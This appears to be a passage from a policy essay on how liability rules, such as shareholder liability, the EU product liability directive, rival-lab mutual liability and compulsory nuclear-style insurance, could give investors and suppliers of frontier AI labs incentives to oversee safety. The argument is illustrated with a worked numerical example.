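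This Massachusetts law gives an investor that learns of a problem a clearer way to avoid liability than the other rules on secondary liability do. In an aiding and abetting case, an investor that has read an alarming report may have to spend years arguing about what it understood and whether it helped. Under the Massachusetts rule, it can avoid liability under that law by sending the state a letter within 60 days. The letter may still be expensive, since it could lead to a fraud case against a company the investor partly owns.

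The law's weakness is that an investor that never learns of the fraud has nothing to report. The legislature addressed part of this problem by defining "knows" to include deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard, so H.I.G. could not have protected itself by leaving the survey unopened. But an investor with no board seat and no right to information might never have received the survey, and it would be hard to call that reckless if nothing else had made the investor suspicious. The law therefore discourages investors from ignoring warnings, but gives them some reason to arrange their rights so that they don't receive any.

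A version for AI could reduce this temptation by requiring investors to ask for safety information. For example, any investor with more than 10% of a frontier lab might have to obtain the outside evaluators' reports every year and tell a regulator if the reports contradicted the lab's public statements. The investor would then gain nothing by declining a right to information, because the law would already require it to have the reports.

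### Suppliers under the EU's new product rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) is a new law on defective products that will apply to software as well as physical goods from December 9, 2026. The maker of a defective product must compensate people for injuries, including medically recognized psychological harm, even if it was careful. A component's maker is also liable if its component made the product defective, unless it can show that the fault lay in the product's design or in the instructions the product's maker gave it. If both are liable, the victim can claim the whole sum from either company.

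These rules apply whether or not a company had a right to inspect or stop anything. A company that sells a product under its own name also counts as its manufacturer, so Microsoft would be liable for a defective Copilot built on OpenAI's models even if it had never joined a safety board. Anyone who imports a product into the EU is liable alongside the foreign manufacturer, which might include a cloud company that sells an American lab's models in Europe. These companies can reduce their expected costs only by making the product safer, which gives them a reason to seek access to the lab's tests.

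The directive exposes investors and suppliers of computing power to much less liability. Shareholders are not among the companies it makes liable. A cloud service can count as a component if the product cannot work without it, but servers that work properly are not defective just because they run a dangerous model. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, mainly for fault-based claims, but withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such a law, and *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that EU lawmakers are divided over bringing it back.

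### The same chance of liability for everyone

In the worked example, suppose a fully neutral statute gave the investor a 60% chance of being held liable after a disaster, whether or not it had an oversight right. Oversight would still cost the investor $240 million, but declining the right would now cost $440 million ($200 million on its stake and $240 million in damages), twice as much as before.

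Under the original figures, the lab would have had to pay the investor at least $20 million to accept the right. Now the investor would give up as much as $200 million to get it, for instance by accepting fewer shares for its money.

A legislature could set the chance of liability at 15% or 20%, instead of 60%, and still give everyone in the example a reason to oversee. If an investor is equally liable whether or not it oversees, oversight is worth its cost when the investor's possible loss on its stake, plus its chance of liability times $20 billion, exceeds $2 billion. Above 10%, even a cloud partner with no shares would send in inspectors if the lab let it, but at 5%, only investors with more than $1 billion at stake would do so.

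An investor can get a veto only if the lab agrees to it. If Anthropic refused, a rule that held investors liable whether or not they oversee the lab would charge Amazon or Google for a risk it had no power to reduce. Either company could sell its shares or invest less, which might send the lab a useful signal but would not prevent a disaster that was already on its way. A statute would work better if it also gave the investors it holds liable a right to see the lab's safety tests.

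### Making each shareholder pay its share

Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed a more systematic version in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991). Under their rule, a company would still pay for its torts first. If it ran out of money, its shareholders would pay the rest in proportion to their holdings, however large the bill. Shareholders would keep limited liability towards banks and other lenders, which, unlike accident victims, can negotiate in advance and protect themselves by charging more interest.

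Suppose a disaster does $20 billion of damage and the lab can pay $8 billion. A shareholder with 27% would owe 27% of the remaining $12 billion, or $3.24 billion. If the lab could pay nothing, as in the worked example, the shareholder would owe $5.4 billion. No shareholder would have to cover for others who could not pay. This limits what a rich investor such as Microsoft can lose, and keeps the risk attached to a share from depending on who owns the other shares.

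Hansmann and Kraakman also had to stop shareholders from avoiding liability by selling as soon as they heard bad news. They proposed that whoever held the shares when victims filed their claims be liable, or whoever held them at an earlier date if managers already knew then that such claims were very likely. Under this rule, a lab's investors would not escape liability by selling between an accident and the first lawsuit.

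The investor in the worked example holds 27%, so it would expect to pay $108 million in damages without oversight and $54 million with it. The table compares this rule with the others. Its last column shows the expected harm to outsiders that this investor would not compensate, once it has made the cheaper choice.

| Rule | Cost without oversight | Cost with oversight | Outsiders' uncompensated harm |
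|---|---|---|---|
| Liability mostly for overseers (5% and 60%) | $220 million | $240 million | $380 million |
| Safe harbour for real oversight (5% for both) | $220 million | $130 million | $190 million |
| Equal liability (60% for both) | $440 million | $240 million | $80 million |
| Each shareholder pays its share (27%) | $308 million | $174 million | $146 million |

Under the last rule, the other shareholders would owe the remaining $146 million, so victims could recover everything if every shareholder paid. This investor would choose to oversee under either the safe harbour or equal liability, but victims do far better under equal liability because the investor is much more likely to compensate them.

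Congress might adopt the shareholder rule without abolishing the older claims against overseers. A court could then also hold the investor liable for the other $14.6 billion, with a 60% chance if it had an oversight right and a 5% chance if it did not. Even if the other shareholders paid nothing, the investor's expected total would be about $262 million with oversight and $323 million without. The investor would owe $5.4 billion after any disaster, so its incentive to prevent one would outweigh the added liability risk of becoming an overseer.

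### Making rival labs pay

In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, Friedman proposes that if one frontier lab caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the others would cover the rest. The proposal is modeled on state funds that collect money from surviving insurers to pay the policyholders of a failed one. Each lab's share would depend on its risk, which a formula might estimate from its computing power and AI revenue.

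Friedman hopes that labs would then watch each other and share safety techniques, because a competitor's mistake could cost them billions. The labs might also set up a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, as many large American law firms have done despite competing for the same clients.

The proposal binds only labs, but some of the investors are also labs. Google develops frontier models, so it would probably have to help pay for a disaster at Anthropic even if it sold every Anthropic share. Microsoft and Amazon might be in the same position, depending on how the law defined a frontier lab. Staying ignorant of Anthropic's safety tests would not save these companies any money. The proposal would affect a venture capital fund only through the value of its shares.

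Each lab's incentive to monitor would depend on its share of the loss that the failed lab couldn't pay. If the failed lab could pay $8 billion of a $20 billion loss, a rival with a 30% share of the remaining $12 billion would owe $3.6 billion. Cutting the chance of the disaster from 2% to 1% would save that rival an expected $36 million, more than the $20 million cost of inspectors. A rival with a 10% share would save only $12 million, so it would leave the inspecting to somebody else.

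The formula could also weaken labs' incentive to be careful. If it counted only computing power and revenue, a lab could not lower its payment by spending more on safety. The labs would have to show their most valuable secrets to their competitors or pay a neutral body to inspect them instead. Any agreement among the labs to slow down could raise antitrust problems.

### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear model

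Lawmakers could place no charge on investors and instead require each lab to buy insurance. Shavell's analysis implies that this works only if the insurer can see how careful the lab is and lower its premiums for taking more care. In the worked example, a fair premium for $20 billion of cover would be $400 million without oversight and $200 million with it.

The owners bear that premium through the value of their shares. An investor with 27% of the lab would bear $108 million of the higher premium or $54 million of the lower one, the same amount it could expect to pay in damages if every shareholder paid its share. Compulsory insurance can therefore give shareholders the same incentive without anybody suing them. The premium is also due every year, so even a manager who gives little thought to rare disasters will notice it. This approach requires insurers that can judge a lab's safety and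 pay $20 billion, and both conditions are hard to meet.

The nuclear industry combines compulsory insurance with a rule, known as channelling, that protects suppliers. International conventions from the 1960s make the operator of a nuclear plant liable for an accident without proof of fault, and victims generally cannot sue the companies that designed the reactor or supplied its parts. The United States achieves much the same result by having the operator's insurance also cover anyone else who is liable. American operators must also contribute if damage from an accident at another operator's reactor exceeds that reactor's own cover, an arrangement somewhat like Friedman's.

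*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes applying the nuclear liability model to frontier AI. The lab alone would be liable for a catastrophe, regardless of fault and up to a cap, and would have to carry insurance. Trout argues that a cap far above $200 billion would not make labs much more careful and would mainly reduce their activity. Exclusive liability keeps premiums down because it reduces litigation and insurers' total risk. Otherwise, the same few insurers might have to cover the lab, its cloud partner and its investors against a single disaster.

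Trout also argues that insurance premiums would counter overconfidence. The most successful labs may be those that most underestimate the danger, because they spend less on precautions and move faster. A premium makes them pay for the risk even if they don't believe in it. No single insurer could bear such losses, so insurers would have to pool their money. They could then share the cost of safety research instead of each hoping that a competitor would pay for it.

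The nuclear record gives this some support. American nuclear insurers send specialist engineers to inspect plants, and one of the industry's mutual insurers requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which also inspects plants. When one company ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took them to the company's board and the government regulator, and the chief executive lost the job. Few of the investors discussed here have exercised that much power over safety. But the institute deals with about a hundred reactors that use well-understood technology, and an insurer would know much less about a new AI model.

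If only the lab can be liable, the investor in the worked example expects to lose $200 million without oversight and $120 million with it, so it still oversees to protect its stake. A cloud partner with no shares has nothing to lose and would have to spend $20 million on inspectors, so it does not oversee. Channelling liability to the lab therefore has the same flaw as a safe harbour that protects everyone, and the rise in pollution after Bestfoods is a reason to take that flaw seriously. Trout's plan relies on insurers to provide the oversight that such a partner would stop providing.

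Insurers do not always do that work. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, collects cases in which they charged too little in order to win customers, or encouraged customers to comply superficially and hide information. Trout now favors a narrow requirement that covers only catastrophes and encourages the labs to form one specialized insurer, ideally a mutual. It would also bar a lab from relying on an insurer that it wholly owns, since the lab would still be covering its losses with its own money. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though the company did not fund the research.

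### Capital flight, small shareholders and empty companies

Investors' first objection to paying for a lab's disasters is that they would invest elsewhere. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz makes a related argument about developers in *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI*. The firm warns that heavy liability could create a "liability cartel" of large companies that can afford the lawsuits, while start-ups leave the market. It proposes capping damages and having each defendant pay only for its own share of the fault. Shareholder liability could make start-ups even more likely to leave, because their backers would have to pay whatever the start-ups could not.

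In the worked example, equal liability seems likely to deter only a little investment. An investor that now declines oversight has expected costs of $220 million. Under equal liability it would oversee and have expected costs of $240 million, so it would decline to invest only if it expected to earn less than $20 million above its present costs. A cautious board would worry more about the sixfold rise in its chance of paying $20 billion. Hansmann and Kraakman's rule would worry it less, because a 27% holder would owe at most $5.4 billion for the same disaster.

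History also suggests that investors can tolerate shareholder liability. Until 1931, California held shareholders liable for their proportionate share of a company's debts, and the state still had plenty of companies. The economist Mark Weinstein studied share prices around the time the rule ended and found no clear sign that investors valued their new protection. American Express had unlimited shareholder liability until 1965, and investors traded its shares throughout that time. But none of these investors had to consider a disaster as large as the one in the worked example.

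Suppliers, however, may avoid countries that hold them liable. A 2010 Indian law let nuclear operators recover damages from companies that had sold them defective equipment, and foreign reactor makers were reluctant to sell there. Nvidia or a cloud company might likewise prefer customers in a country that did not hold it liable. A government could reduce the advantage to labs of moving abroad by requiring any lab that sells models in its market to carry the same insurance, wherever it trains them.

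Small shareholders object instead that they cannot supervise the lab. Under the proportional rule, a pension fund that owns 0.1% of the lab would owe $20 million after a disaster. Oversight that halved the chance of a disaster would cut the fund's expected bill by $200,000, a hundredth of what the inspectors cost. That saving is too small to get a fund with shares in thousands of companies to read one lab's test results.

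Hansmann and Kraakman argue that shareholder liability can work even if shareholders do not oversee the company. If shareholders might have to pay for a disaster, they will pay less for shares in a lab that looks dangerous, and managers who own shares or need to raise money will care about the lower price. This depends on outsiders being able to tell a dangerous lab from a safe one, so it would work much better if evaluators such as METR published their findings. It is also slow, and a lab with as much cash as Anthropic can ignore its share price for some time.

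A legislature could instead hold only large shareholders liable, using something like the 10% threshold in Massachusetts. That would spare pension funds and concentrate the incentive to inspect on investors with the money and expertise to do it. But it would leave part of the damages unpaid, and some investors would hold 9.9% to avoid liability. Google already has a contract that limits its share of Anthropic, so it could easily write a limit that keeps it below the threshold.

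Evasion is the most serious of the three problems. An investor could hold its shares through a subsidiary that owned nothing else, so that after a disaster the shareholder would be as judgment-proof as the lab. The usual answer is to treat the subsidiary's owner as the shareholder. Massachusetts counts indirect holdings, and the European Commission traced Goldman's interest in Prysmian through its funds and several intermediate companies. A statute could also require any company that held a large part of a lab to prove that it could pay, or to buy insurance.

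It would be harder to stop the shares from moving to investors who cannot be made to pay. The legal scholar Joseph Grundfest objected in 1992 that Hansmann and Kraakman's rule would shift risky companies' shares to investors beyond the reach of American courts. These investors would bid more for the shares because they would not expect to pay damages. The lab would then have fewer owners like Microsoft, which can understand a safety test, and more funds with no experience of safety testing.

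An investor could also avoid liability by giving up its shares. Google can already provide some of its funding to Anthropic through a note, and lenders would owe nothing under Hansmann and Kraakman's rule. A cloud partner could take a percentage of the lab's revenue and own no shares. Lawmakers could try to define every arrangement that resembles ownership, but lawyers would probably invent new ones faster. Compulsory insurance is much harder to avoid this way, because the lab has to pay the premium whoever funds it and in whatever form.
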